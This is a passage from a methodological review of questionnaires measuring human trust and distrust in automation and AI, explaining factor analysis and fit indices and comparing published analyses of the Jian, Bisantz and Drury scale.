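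Wright and colleagues scored the same experiment both ways. Twenty participants worked with a software agent that helped them decide whether people in a simulated environment were threats. In one condition, the agent explained its reasoning and showed what it had inferred from the participant's input. In another, participants had to fill in missing parts of the reasoning.

| | Agent explains and shows what it inferred | Participant fills in the reasoning |
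|---|---|---|
| **Trust score** | 5.16 | 4.50 |
| **Distrust score** | 2.14 | 2.55 |
| **Single score, worked out from the other two** | 5.45 | 4.90 |

With the single score, the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.01). With separate scores, neither the fall in trust nor the rise in distrust was significant, though the p-value for trust was only just above 0.05. A researcher could therefore use the same answers to report either that filling in the reasoning reduced trust or that it had no clear effect on trust or distrust.

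This comparison gives little support to Wright and colleagues' recommendation to score trust and distrust separately, because trust fell and distrust rose, as the one-dimension view predicts. A single score was probably better at detecting the change because averaging more items reduces random error. If the two scores had risen together, the single score would have hidden most of the change.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust, even though the questionnaire used most often in the field has five distrust items. Some researchers presumably collect answers to these items and then publish them as part of a trust score.

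Researchers often change the wording of the statements too. Scharowski and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers do this in more than half of publications, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such changes can affect how people answer, so scores from different studies may not be comparable even when the researchers scored the questionnaire the same way.

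### Other questionnaires

A questionnaire can help show whether trust and distrust are separate only if it includes items on both. Most other well-known automation questionnaires do not. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduces the items of several.

| Questionnaire | Items | Items about distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Muir (1989) | 4 | None |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) | 12 | 5 |
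| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | 25 | None |
| Merritt (2011) | 6 | None |
| Schaefer (2013) | 40 | 5 about faults, such as errors and malfunctions |
| Hoffman and colleagues (2018) | 8 | 1 |

Muir asks, for example, how far people can count on a system to do its job. Madsen and Gregor ask about much more, including whether users understand the system and would miss it if it were gone, but all 25 of their statements are favourable. Factor analysis of such questionnaires can identify several kinds of trust but not a distrust factor, because none of the items are about distrust.

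The same is true of a questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues published in 2017. They adapted three of Madsen and Gregor's groups of items to measure trust in what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that people's answers to this questionnaire were only weakly related to their answers on the Jian scale. A finding about trust from one questionnaire may therefore not hold for the other.

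In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues recommend their eight items for studies of AI systems that explain their output. The one distrust item, "I am wary of the [tool]", comes from the Jian scale. If answers to it don't correlate with answers to the other seven, wariness could be a separate attitude, or people could find the statement confusing. Researchers would need several distrust items to tell which.

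Schaefer's questionnaire has several unfavourable items, but respondents answer by estimating what percentage of the time a robot will do various things. Anyone who expects a robot to malfunction 20% of the time should expect it to function successfully about 80% of the time, so answers to those two items should be close to opposites whatever the respondent's attitude to the robot. None of the five fault items is about whether the robot might deceive or harm anyone.

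Some AI researchers have used word pairs that Ohanian developed in 1990 for measuring the credibility of celebrities in advertisements. Respondents mark one point between "honest" and "dishonest", or between "reliable" and "unreliable". They cannot give high ratings to both words in a pair, so the format itself imposes a single dimension. On the Jian scale, people rate favourable and unfavourable statements separately and can agree with both. The scale has enough statements of each kind for researchers to look for two factors using factor analysis.

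## How factor analysis compares a one-factor with a two-factor model

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between people's answers to different items. If people who call a system reliable also tend to call it dependable, one attitude may have produced both answers. Researchers use factor analysis to work out how few factors could have produced all the correlations in a questionnaire.

### From attitudes to answers

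The method treats each answer as the sum of two parts:

answer = loading × factor + error

All of these are in standard units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose the item "I can trust the system" has a loading of 0.8 on trust. Someone whose trust is one standard deviation above average should then answer about 0.8 standard deviations above average. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word. Researchers usually assume that the errors of different items are unrelated, so two items can correlate only through their factors:

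- two items on the same factor: correlation = loading × loading
- two items on different factors: correlation = loading × factor correlation × loading

In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) write both rules as one equation, Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ, where Σ contains the correlations between items, Λ the loadings, Φ the correlations between factors, and Ψ the error variances.

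In the invented example below, people rate a chatbot on two trust items and two distrust items.

| | Trust it | Reliable | Suspicious of it | Wary of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust it** | 1 | | | |
| **Reliable** | 0.64 | 1 | | |
| **Suspicious of it** | −0.48 | −0.48 | 1 | |
| **Wary of it** | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0.64 | 1 |

With two factors, loadings of 0.8 explain the correlation within each pair, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation across pairs must then satisfy 0.8 × factor correlation × 0.8 = −0.48, which gives a factor correlation of −0.75.

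This is stronger than the −0.59 correlation a researcher would get by averaging each pair of items and comparing the two averages, because the averages contain random error. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two averages' reliabilities. (Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error.) Both reliabilities are 0.78 in the example, and −0.59 divided by 0.78 is about −0.75. The correlation of −0.70 that Scharowski and colleagues found on the Jian scale is also between average scores, so the correlation between the underlying factors should be somewhat stronger.

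### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets every item load on every factor and has software find the loadings. If there are two or more factors, the loadings are not unique because, as SAS's *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables* explains, one can rotate the factors without affecting the fit. Each row of this table reproduces the chatbot correlations exactly.

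| Solution | Loadings of the trust items | Loadings of the distrust items |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors correlated at −0.75 | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 |
| Two uncorrelated factors | 0.73 and −0.33 | −0.33 and 0.73 |
| Two uncorrelated factors, rotated differently | 0.75 and 0.28 | −0.75 and 0.28 |

The first row looks like the two-dimension view. In the third row, the first factor runs from distrust to trust, as in the one-dimension view, and the second is a weak tendency to agree with all four statements. These descriptions fit the same answers equally well, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit.

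Some common rotations force factors to be uncorrelated, whatever the data, so a report of "uncorrelated factors" from such a rotation is not evidence that trust and distrust are unrelated. In the second row, their negative relation appears in the loadings of −0.33 instead of in a correlation between the factors.

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. The software then estimates the remaining parameters and calculates how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. A fair test of the two-dimension view lets the two factors correlate. If the researcher fixed the factor correlation at zero, the model would predict no correlation between trust items and distrust items and would fail to reproduce the −0.48.

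Fixing loadings at zero can exaggerate the correlation between factors. Answers to "I am wary of the system" might depend partly on low trust and partly on distrust. If the model leaves out the link to trust, the estimated factor correlation has to account for it. Rönkkö and Cho simulated answers from two factors with a true correlation of 0.70. When a third of one factor's items also depended on the other factor and the model left this out, the average estimate rose to 0.82. When two thirds did, it rose to about 0.89. Confirmatory analyses can therefore make trust and distrust look closer to opposites than they are.

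### What a single factor leaves unexplained

It helps to reverse-score the distrust items before fitting one factor to the chatbot answers. The correlations between trust and distrust items then become +0.48, while those between two items of the same kind stay at 0.64. The best one-factor fit gives each of the four items a loading of about 0.73, which implies a correlation of 0.53 between any two items. One factor therefore underestimates the correlation between two items of the same kind by 0.11 and overestimates the correlation between a trust item and a distrust item by 0.05.

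Researchers summarise such discrepancies with several measures of fit. The last column below gives the one-factor results for the chatbot example, assuming 200 people answered and their answers had exactly these correlations.

| Measure | What it measures | Usual cutoff | One-factor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (χ²) | Total discrepancy, multiplied by sample size | Not statistically significant (p > 0.05) | 28.4, p < 0.001 |
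| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Discrepancy per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size | 0.06 or lower | 0.26 |
| SRMR (standardized root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and implied correlations | 0.08 or lower | 0.06 |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which all items are unrelated | 0.95 or higher | 0.91 |

A model's degrees of freedom (df) are the number of correlations it has to explain minus the number of quantities it estimates. Four items have six correlations. A one-factor model estimates four loadings, which leaves two degrees of freedom. A two-factor model also estimates the correlation between the factors, which leaves one. A correct model should have a χ² roughly equal to its degrees of freedom. RMSEA is √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], where N is the number of people.

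The two-factor model fits the example perfectly because the example was built from it. The one-factor model fails on three measures but passes on SRMR, even though the discrepancies are the same for every measure.

The cutoffs for RMSEA, SRMR and CFI come from a simulation that Hu and Bentler published in 1999. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner, 2025) reports that Hu and Bentler simulated only questionnaires with 15 items and three factors and warned against applying the cutoffs too widely, but most researchers ignored the warning.

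*Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) reviews what else affects the measures. When a model is wrong, a larger sample tends to worsen χ² and RMSEA but improve CFI and SRMR. Higher loadings also make a wrong model look worse on χ², RMSEA and SRMR. A one-factor model could therefore fail on a carefully written questionnaire and pass on a sloppy one, even if the true correlation between trust and distrust is the same in both. The 2023 paper and its 2025 successor both recommend working out cutoffs for each questionnaire and sample by simulating answers from a model known to be right and from one known to be wrong.

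### How far from −1?

The one-factor model is a special case of the two-factor model in which the correlation between the factors is exactly −1. In that case, the predicted correlation between two items on different factors is minus the product of their loadings. Reverse scoring the items on one factor removes the minus sign, so the predicted correlations are the same as in a one-factor model. For the 12 items of the Jian scale, the one-factor model has 54 degrees of freedom and the two-factor model has 53, because the two-factor model also estimates the factor correlation.

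Because one model is contained in the other, researchers can subtract the two χ² values. With one degree of freedom, a difference above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. A significant difference means the factor correlation is unlikely to be exactly −1, but it could still be very close. The next table shows the χ² difference for three factor correlations, with all loadings still at 0.8 and again assuming that the sample reproduces the correlations exactly.

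| Factor correlation | 200 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 28.4 | 142.4 | 712.6 |
| −0.95 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 45.4 |
| −0.98 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 |

If the correlation between trust and distrust is −0.95, researchers would keep the one-factor model with a sample of 200 people but reject it with 1,000, even though trust and distrust are equally close to opposites in both samples. In the larger sample, the one-factor model would still meet the usual cutoffs for RMSEA, SRMR and CFI. With 5,000 people, even a correlation of −0.98 leads to rejection, and Rönkkö and Cho remark that two factors that close are difficult to interpret as distinct concepts.

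Rönkkö and Cho recommend looking at the size of the factor correlation and its 95% confidence interval to judge whether two measures may be measuring the same thing. Ignoring the sign, they see no evidence of a problem if the whole interval lies below 0.8, a marginal problem if its upper end reaches 0.8, a moderate one if it reaches 0.9, and a severe one if it reaches 1. These cutoffs are based more on custom than on theory. Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers generally accepted factors correlated below 0.8 as distinct, objected above 0.9, and disagreed in between. Researchers who want a significance test can compare the two-factor model with one whose correlation is fixed at −0.9 rather than −1.

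Trust and distrust scores can correlate well short of −1 even if they measure a single construct. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one working only above freezing and the other only below. Each shows zero when the temperature is outside its range. Their readings correlate at only about 0.45, yet both measure temperature. Trust and distrust items could behave similarly on a single scale with a neutral zone. Rönkkö and Cho mention happiness and sadness as a possible case, and say researchers should consider whether there is a common scale before interpreting the correlation.

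### Reliability and overall factors

Researchers who add all 12 items of a questionnaire into one score often defend this by reporting a high Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of reliability. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*, for example, quotes a study that took values of 0.90 to 0.92 to show that a survey was "measuring one construct". Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, a sequel to an article by Sijtsma alone on the uses and misuses of alpha, show why this does not follow. Alpha can be written as:

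alpha = (number of items)² × average covariance between items / variance of the total score

A covariance is a correlation before conversion to standard units. The formula for alpha uses only the average of the covariances, but the evidence about factors comes from how they differ from one another. In the chatbot example, the average correlation after reverse scoring is 0.53 and alpha is 0.82. Four items that all correlated at 0.53 would fit one factor perfectly and have the same alpha.

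Alpha can be high even if the two groups of items are uncorrelated. For example, a questionnaire with seven trust items and five distrust items has an alpha of 0.84 if items of the same kind correlate at 0.64 and items of different kinds correlate at 0.

A defender of the one-dimension view might accept two factors but argue that a broader attitude, such as overall trust, causes both. A second-order model treats this attitude as a factor on which the two original factors load, just as items load on a factor. With only two original factors, this cannot be tested. Their correlation has to equal the product of their loadings on the overall factor, and many pairs of loadings give the same product. A correlation of −0.75 could come from loadings of about 0.87 and −0.87, or from 1 and −0.75. The researcher has to fix one of the loadings, or make them equal in size, and the model then fits exactly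 as well as a model with two correlated factors.

*Validation of the Chinese Version of the Procrastination at Work Scale* contains a real example, also with 12 items. The model with two correlated factors had a χ² of 183.29, and adding a second-order factor did not change it. RMSEA rose from 0.10 to 0.11 only because the second-order model had one fewer degree of freedom. *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale (CIS)* reports the same equivalence for two factors correlated at 0.80. A two-factor result on a trust questionnaire could therefore still reflect an overall attitude that drives both factors, but a second-order model's good fit is not evidence that such an attitude exists.

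### Adding a factor for wording

The trust and distrust items of the Jian scale differ in wording as well as in meaning. To allow for wording effects, researchers keep one factor for the attitude and add wording factors that are uncorrelated with it. *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* uses one wording factor for positive items and another for negative items. *Wording Effects and the Factor Structure*, a study of a hospital questionnaire on anxiety and depression, adds one for the negative items only. Random intercept item factor analysis instead uses a single wording factor, on which all items have the same loading before any reverse scoring. This factor represents a person's tendency to agree, or to choose high numbers, whatever the statement. *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* compares this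 model with one-factor and two-factor models of a self-esteem questionnaire.

For the four chatbot items, the random intercept version is the third row of the rotation table. It fits perfectly, with one trust dimension and a weak tendency to agree. A model with a wording factor for the negative items alone also fits perfectly. Each distrust item then loads −0.60 on trust and 0.53 on the wording factor, so the correlation between the two distrust items is still 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64.

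The second of these models can always fit at least as well as two correlated factors. Any distrust factor can be split into a part that mirrors trust and a remainder unrelated to it. Calling the remainder "negative wording" does not change the equations. The wording model is also more flexible, because it lets the size of the remainder vary from item to item. In the hospital study, one factor plus a negative-wording factor fitted significantly better than one factor alone, with an RMSEA of 0.039 and a CFI of 0.979. Such an improvement alone cannot show whether the extra factor reflects wording or a real difference in what the negative items measure. Researchers need other evidence, such as what happens to the factor when they reword the items.

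### Why two factors do not show coexistence

The 30 invented people described earlier would have produced two factors, even though none of them had both high trust and high distrust. Correlations also don't show how high people's scores are. Suppose most drivers in one group rate their trust in a lane-keeping system between 5 and 7 and their distrust between 4 and 6. A second group gives the same answers, except that every distrust rating is 3 points lower. The correlations would be the same in both groups, and so would the factor analysis. But many drivers in the first group would have both high trust and high distrust, and nobody in the second would.

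If trust and distrust have a strong negative correlation, few people score well above the group's average on both. For example, if both follow a normal distribution and correlate at −0.75, only about one person in 5,000 is more than one standard deviation above average on both. A two-factor model could therefore fit a study's data very well even if no participant scored that high on both. To find people with both attitudes, researchers have to compare each respondent's trust and distrust scores.

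## What factor analyses of the questionnaire have found

Jian, Bisantz and Drury showed that the words behind their questionnaire were opposites in meaning, but left open whether people's ratings of a machine also form a single dimension. Researchers have since published at least seven factor analyses of the Jian scale, one in 2008 and the rest since 2022. All seven support two factors, one for the distrust items and one for the trust items. Their conclusions differ much more on how closely the factors are related and whether researchers should still add the items up.

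### Tests of one factor against two

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid and fill in the Jian scale after each of three trials. According to Wright and colleagues, who later followed much of the same procedure, Spain's team reverse-scored the distrust items and compared three models: one factor, two uncorrelated factors and two correlated factors. The model with two correlated factors fit best. The item about familiarity had a loading of only 0.34, so it fit poorly with the other trust items.

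Sixty students are few for a confirmatory analysis. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that researchers should ideally have 20 observations for each quantity a model estimates. For 12 items, a model with two correlated factors estimates 25 quantities (12 loadings, 12 error variances and one factor correlation), so researchers would ideally have 500 observations. Spain's team had at most 180 questionnaires, and three from one student carry less information than three from different students.

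Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, which they registered in advance. They recruited American adults online and showed each of them a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one stated, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system". The team analysed all 2,970 questionnaires from the 1,485 participants together.

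| Measure | Cutoff the team used | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² (degrees of freedom) | Not significant | 2,857 (54) | 1,257 (53) |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model misses every cutoff. Sample size alone cannot explain this, since a large sample does not make SRMR and CFI look worse. The two-factor model also reduces χ² by 1,600 at the cost of a single extra estimate. (The team used a version of χ² corrected for answers that do not follow a normal distribution, so subtracting the two values is not an exact test, but a drop of this size leaves little doubt.)

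The two-factor model does not fit well on every measure either. Its RMSEA is 0.103, far above the cutoff of 0.06 that Scharowski and colleagues used. They gave more weight to SRMR and CFI, which the model passes, and to the improvement over one factor. The high RMSEA means that two factors, though a better description than one, leave some of the correlations between items unexplained. One likely reason for the high RMSEA is that some statements are near-duplicates. In Wright and colleagues' data, for instance, answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlate at 0.90. Another is that high loadings worsen RMSEA, and five of the seven trust items have loadings above 0.8.

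The single factor is in effect the trust factor, and it predicts answers about deception rather poorly. "The AI is reliable" has a loading of 0.96 in both models, and the loadings of the other trust items hardly change either. The distrust items all have lower loadings in the one-factor model. "Underhanded" drops from 0.68 to 0.48 and "deceptive" from 0.74 to 0.59.

### Two factors without a one-factor comparison

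Several other teams found two factors but did not fit a one-factor model for comparison. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues describe two surveys of 270 Americans each. Participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In the first survey, the application had previously performed well or badly. In the second, it had treated the user fairly or unfairly.

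The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis on the first survey and found two factors. Four of the five distrust items loaded on one factor and all seven trust items on the other. The fifth distrust item, "I am wary of the system", loaded on both, at 0.40 on the distrust factor and 0.48 on the trust factor. The researchers therefore used the second survey to compare two versions of a two-factor model. The version with "wary" among the distrust items, its usual place, had an RMSEA of 0.09 and a CFI of 0.96. The version with it among the trust items fit worse, with an RMSEA of 0.11 and a CFI of 0.94. Neither version met the RMSEA cutoff of 0.06 that the researchers cite. Both versions have two factors, so comparing them does not test whether two factors fit better than one.

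It makes sense that wariness would fall between the factors. A person may be wary of a system because they expect it to do harm, or only because it has not yet earned their trust. Scharowski and colleagues' results also support this, since "wary" kept the highest loading of the five distrust items when they fitted a single factor. But in Wright and colleagues' full set of questionnaires, of all the distrust items, "wary" correlated most weakly with the trust items, between 0.25 and 0.38 after reverse scoring. Their participants were supervising a machine, and may have thought staying wary was part of the job however good the machine was.

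Wright and colleagues combined six experiments by the US Army Research Laboratory in which people worked with a software agent to find targets in a simulated environment. They analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people, and then only the first usable questionnaire from each person. The second analysis was sensible because 40 people had supplied 322 of the 503 questionnaires.

The team kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor accounts for more than one item's worth of variation. In the full set, the first three eigenvalues were 7.20, 1.98 and 0.56, so two factors were kept. After reverse scoring, the two factors correlated at 0.56 in the full set and 0.69 in the set of 91. Without reverse scoring, trust and distrust would correlate at −0.56 and −0.69.

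Wright and colleagues describe the fit of the two factors as good, but the only fit statistic they give is χ², which was significant in both sets. Their figures give an RMSEA of about 0.08 in each set. Their analysis was exploratory and let every item load on both factors, so a good fit should have been easier to get than in a confirmatory analysis. They also report that correlated factors fitted slightly better than uncorrelated ones, which cannot be right for an exploratory analysis because rotating the factors does not change the fit.

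For *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022) translated the questionnaire into Chinese and had a bilingual psychologist translate it back into English as a check. They gave it to 310 adults for an exploratory analysis and another 508 for a confirmatory one. They do not describe any particular system for respondents to rate, and they see the scale as a measure of people's general tendency to trust automation. The exploratory analysis also found two factors. It compared the eigenvalues with those from random data, which is more accurate than keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

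The confirmatory model had an RMSEA of 0.05 and a CFI of 0.97, the best fit in any of these studies. Lower loadings may partly explain the good fit. They ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, compared with up to 0.96 in Scharowski and colleagues' data. Cai and colleagues call the two-factor model the best-fitting one but do not report the fit of any other. They also write that they replicated the structure of the original questionnaire. They found the same division into five and seven items, but Jian and colleagues had interpreted those two groups as opposite ends of one dimension.

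Yamani and colleagues handled repeated questionnaires more carefully. They reanalysed four experiments in which 129 students used a simple flight simulator while an imperfect alarm system helped them watch the gauges. Each student rated the alarm more than once. Students who trust the alarm more than others do may also distrust it less, and any one student may distrust it more on the trials when they trust it less. An ordinary analysis mixes these two relations, while a multilevel analysis estimates them separately.

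Yamani and colleagues specified separate trust and distrust factors, with an overall trust factor above them. A model with only two factors below the overall one normally cannot be tested, but this one also included answers to another questionnaire, which provided the additional correlations needed. If distrust were the reverse of trust, it should have had a very strong negative loading on the overall factor. It did not, and the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are only loosely correlated. They do not describe a one-factor model for comparison.

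Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2023) studied an AI system that estimated property values. They also found separate trust and distrust factors, but had to drop two of the 12 items. Scharowski and colleagues, who include all three researchers, describe the study as preliminary. The system carried little risk for users and always behaved in a trustworthy way, so users had little reason to distrust it.

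| Study | Respondents | What they rated | Two-factor result | Relation between trust and distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and colleagues | 60 students, three trials each | An aid for a monitoring task | Better than one factor | Correlated factors fitted best |
| Cai and colleagues | 508 Chinese adults, after 310 for exploration | No particular system | RMSEA 0.05, CFI 0.97 | In the expected direction |
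| Perrig and colleagues | Users of a single AI system | Property valuations | Supported, with two items dropped | Correlated factors |
| Wright and colleagues | 91 people, 503 questionnaires | An agent that finds targets | RMSEA about 0.08, worked out from χ² | −0.56, or −0.69 for first questionnaires |
| Yamani and colleagues | 129 students, repeated trials | An alarm in a flight simulator | Distinct factors | Loose |
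| McGrath and colleagues | 270 American adults, after 270 for exploration | Descriptions of AI applications | RMSEA 0.09, CFI 0.96 | No figure in the article |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 American adults, 2,970 questionnaires | Videos of a chatbot and a car | RMSEA 0.103, CFI 0.952; better than one factor | −0.70 between the two scores |

The agreement is impressive because people separated the two kinds of item whether they were working with an alarm, watching a video or answering in Chinese about no system in particular. But they all answered the same 12 items, so anything that separates the first five items from the rest, such as their negative wording, would do so in every study. The seven results are therefore much weaker evidence about trust and distrust in general than seven results from different questionnaires would be.

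### Which questionnaires the Army team deleted

Before their analysis, Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires that people seemed to have filled in carelessly. They used standard rules to delete questionnaires that were incomplete, had the same answer to all 12 items, or were finished in under six seconds. They also deleted questionnaires they considered contradictory, meaning that at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers.

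Suppose an operator thinks the agent is very good at finding targets but has seen it hide its mistakes. The operator answers 6 to "confident", "dependable", "reliable" and "I can trust it", and also 6 to "deceptive", "suspicious" and "wary". The rule would delete this questionnaire, as well as one from a newcomer who answers 2 to all seven items because they have no basis for a view. Of the five invented respondents introduced earlier, only the contented user and the disappointed user would remain.

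The rule therefore counts as errors exactly the answers that the two-dimension view predicts. Some surely were errors, since a person who ticks 6 without reading gives the same answers as the operator, but we can't tell which from the answers alone. Scharowski and colleagues used checks that do not depend on what people think of the system. They included two items with instructions to choose a particular answer, and asked respondents about the quality of their own answers. These checks removed only 15 of 1,500 people.

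Wright and colleagues deleted 101 of 604 questionnaires, 95 of them from a single experiment, but do not report how many broke the rule about contradictory answers. Some of the deleted questionnaires came from stand-ins for missing participants. If the rule removed many questionnaires, it probably made the relation between trust and distrust look more negative, because it excluded people who scored similarly on both. The true correlations could then be weaker than −0.56 and −0.69. The deletions would tend to favour a single factor, so they do not undermine the finding of two. But they make the data unsuitable for estimating how many operators both trusted and distrusted the agent.

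### How closely are trust and distrust related?

The best-documented figure is the correlation of −0.70 that Scharowski and colleagues reported between people's trust and distrust scores. Two adjustments help to interpret it, and they change it in opposite directions. The adjusted figures are not in their paper but are rough calculations from its published results.

The first adjustment corrects for random error, in the same way as in the chatbot example. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for the trust score and 0.88 for the distrust score:

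−0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ −0.77

The published 95% confidence interval, −0.72 to −0.68, becomes about −0.79 to −0.75 after the same correction. The corrected interval is just inside the range in which Rönkkö and Cho see no evidence that two measures capture the same thing. The correlation is also strong, and trust and distrust would share about 59% of their variation (0.77² ≈ 0.59).

The second adjustment accounts for the experiment's design. Scharowski and colleagues showed people one good system and one bad one, and the average scores differed a lot between the two.

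| | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Good chatbot** | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| **Bad chatbot** | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| **Good car** | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| **Bad car** | 2.06 | 4.95 |

For the car, average trust is 2.04 points lower in the bad condition and average distrust is 2.05 points higher, almost exactly as expected if trust and distrust are one dimension. But these differences would produce a strong negative correlation across the whole experiment even if trust and distrust were uncorrelated among people who watched the same video. People who watched a bad system would tend to have low trust and high distrust, and people who watched a good one would tend to have the reverse.

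One can remove this effect with the published values of eta squared, which is the share of the variation in a score that the difference between good and bad systems explains. It was 0.45 for trust and 0.41 for distrust. In standard units, the difference between conditions contributes −√(0.45 × 0.41), or about −0.43, to the total correlation of −0.70. That leaves −0.27 for differences between people in the same condition. The variation left within conditions is 0.55 for trust and 0.59 for distrust, so the correlation within conditions is:

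−0.27 / √(0.55 × 0.59) ≈ −0.47

Random error still affects this figure, and it makes up a larger share of the variation once the difference between conditions is removed. Correcting for that error as well gives a correlation of about −0.56, assuming the amount of error is the same in both conditions. Wright and colleagues found the same correlation in their full set of questionnaires, from people who all worked with broadly similar agents. The match may be a coincidence, given the questionnaires they deleted.

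The correlation of −0.77 is relevant to a company that replaces a bad chatbot with a good one, which can expect trust to rise and distrust to fall by similar amounts. The correlations of −0.47 and −0.56 are relevant when comparing people who have seen the same behaviour. Among them, a person's trust only moderately predicts their distrust. Studies that mix good and bad systems will therefore tend to make trust and distrust look more like opposites than studies of a single system do, even if the participants think in the same way. This may be part of the reason Yamani and colleagues, whose students all used the same kind of alarm, found only a loose relation.

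Scharowski and colleagues combined answers about good and bad systems, which also makes their rejection of the one-factor model more convincing. The combined answers were more likely to fit a single factor than answers about either kind of system alone, and the model still fitted badly.

A correlation of −0.47 does not show that anybody both trusted and distrusted the same system. In the invented group of 30 people described earlier, the correlation was −0.5 and nobody was high on both. If the scores of people who watched the good car were normally distributed, the published averages and a correlation of −0.47 would put about 5% of them above the midpoint of both scales, but if the scores formed an L-shape, nobody would be above both midpoints. The team found that answers were not normally distributed, so the 5% is only an illustration. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that researchers could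 sort users into four groups by whether their trust and distrust are high or low, but do not report how many of their own participants fell into each.

### One score, two scores or three items

The teams drew opposite conclusions about scoring from similar results. Scharowski and colleagues "strongly advise against" adding all 12 items into one score or reversing the distrust items, and recommend reporting separate trust and distrust scores. They had registered a hypothesis about the total score before collecting data, but left it untested because the two-factor result did not support using a total. Wright and colleagues also favour separate scores, as do Yamani and colleagues.

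McGrath and colleagues kept the total score. They accept that their two factors might reflect the negative wording of some items, or that a broader trust factor might underlie both. They conclude that the scale is fit to measure trust because its 12 items have high internal consistency (alpha = 0.94). This argument is weak because a questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its two groups of items are unrelated.

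Scharowski and colleagues' conclusion is easier to defend than their argument for it. If trust and distrust correlate at about −0.77 across good and bad systems, a total score will detect most differences between such systems. In their experiment, it would have shown much the same effect as the two separate scores. A poor fit for a one-factor model does not make the total useless, so their blanket advice against it goes further than the factor analysis requires. The total is misleading when trust and distrust do not move in opposite directions, for example when an update makes a system both more capable and more deceptive, and researchers cannot rule this out in advance.

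The two recommendations also differ in what they allow other people to do. Anyone who has both average scores can work out the total:

total = (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) / 12

This gives 5.0 for the good chatbot and 2.5 for the bad one. Because readers can't recover the trust and distrust scores from the total, a paper that reports the total alone is useful only to those who accept the one-dimension view. Reporting the two scores separately makes the paper useful to readers who hold either view.

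Cai and colleagues also averaged all 12 items, with higher scores meaning more trust, although they had found two factors. They do not mention reversing the distrust items first. Without that step, a person who becomes more suspicious of a system gets a higher trust score. Their figures suggest that at least part of the analysis used unreversed answers. With the distrust items reversed, their reported alpha of 0.89 for 12 items implies an average item-total correlation of about 0.6 or more, but the correlations they list run from 0.31 to 0.54.

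McGrath and colleagues kept the total score and also looked for a shorter version of the questionnaire, because twelve items take too long when researchers want to measure trust repeatedly while someone works. They compared the items by how closely each correlated with the total score, how much each contributed to the scale's internal consistency, and how well each predicted people's intention to use the system. The three items they kept ask whether people feel confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it, and none is a distrust item.

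The method made this outcome likely. Seven of the 12 items are about trust, so trust items make up more of the total score, and the items that correlate most strongly with it will usually be trust items. Depending on the application, the correlation with the rest of the scale was 0.46 to 0.76 for "Underhanded" and 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust it". A team that assumed two factors would have picked the best trust items and the best distrust items.

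McGrath and colleagues tested the short version in two further surveys about the assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In each survey, half of the participants answered the full questionnaire and half the short one. In one survey, some participants read that the assistant had put plans from paying companies at the top of its list without telling the user. They gave it an average of 2.92 on the short version, compared with 5.30 from participants who read about an honest assistant. The averages on the full questionnaire were 3.19 and 4.79, so the short version detected the lower trust at least as well. But a user who suspects the assistant of working for somebody else could give the same three answers as a user who merely thinks it is bad at finding cheap plans.

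## Wording, item order and item content as other explanations of the second factor

In the Jian scale, four things change at once between item 5 and item 6.

| | Items 1 to 5 | Items 6 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitude** | Distrust | Trust |
| **Phrasing** | Unfavourable to the system | Favourable to the system |
| **Position** | First | Last |
| **Content** | Mostly deception, intent and harm | Mostly confidence, reliability and dependability |

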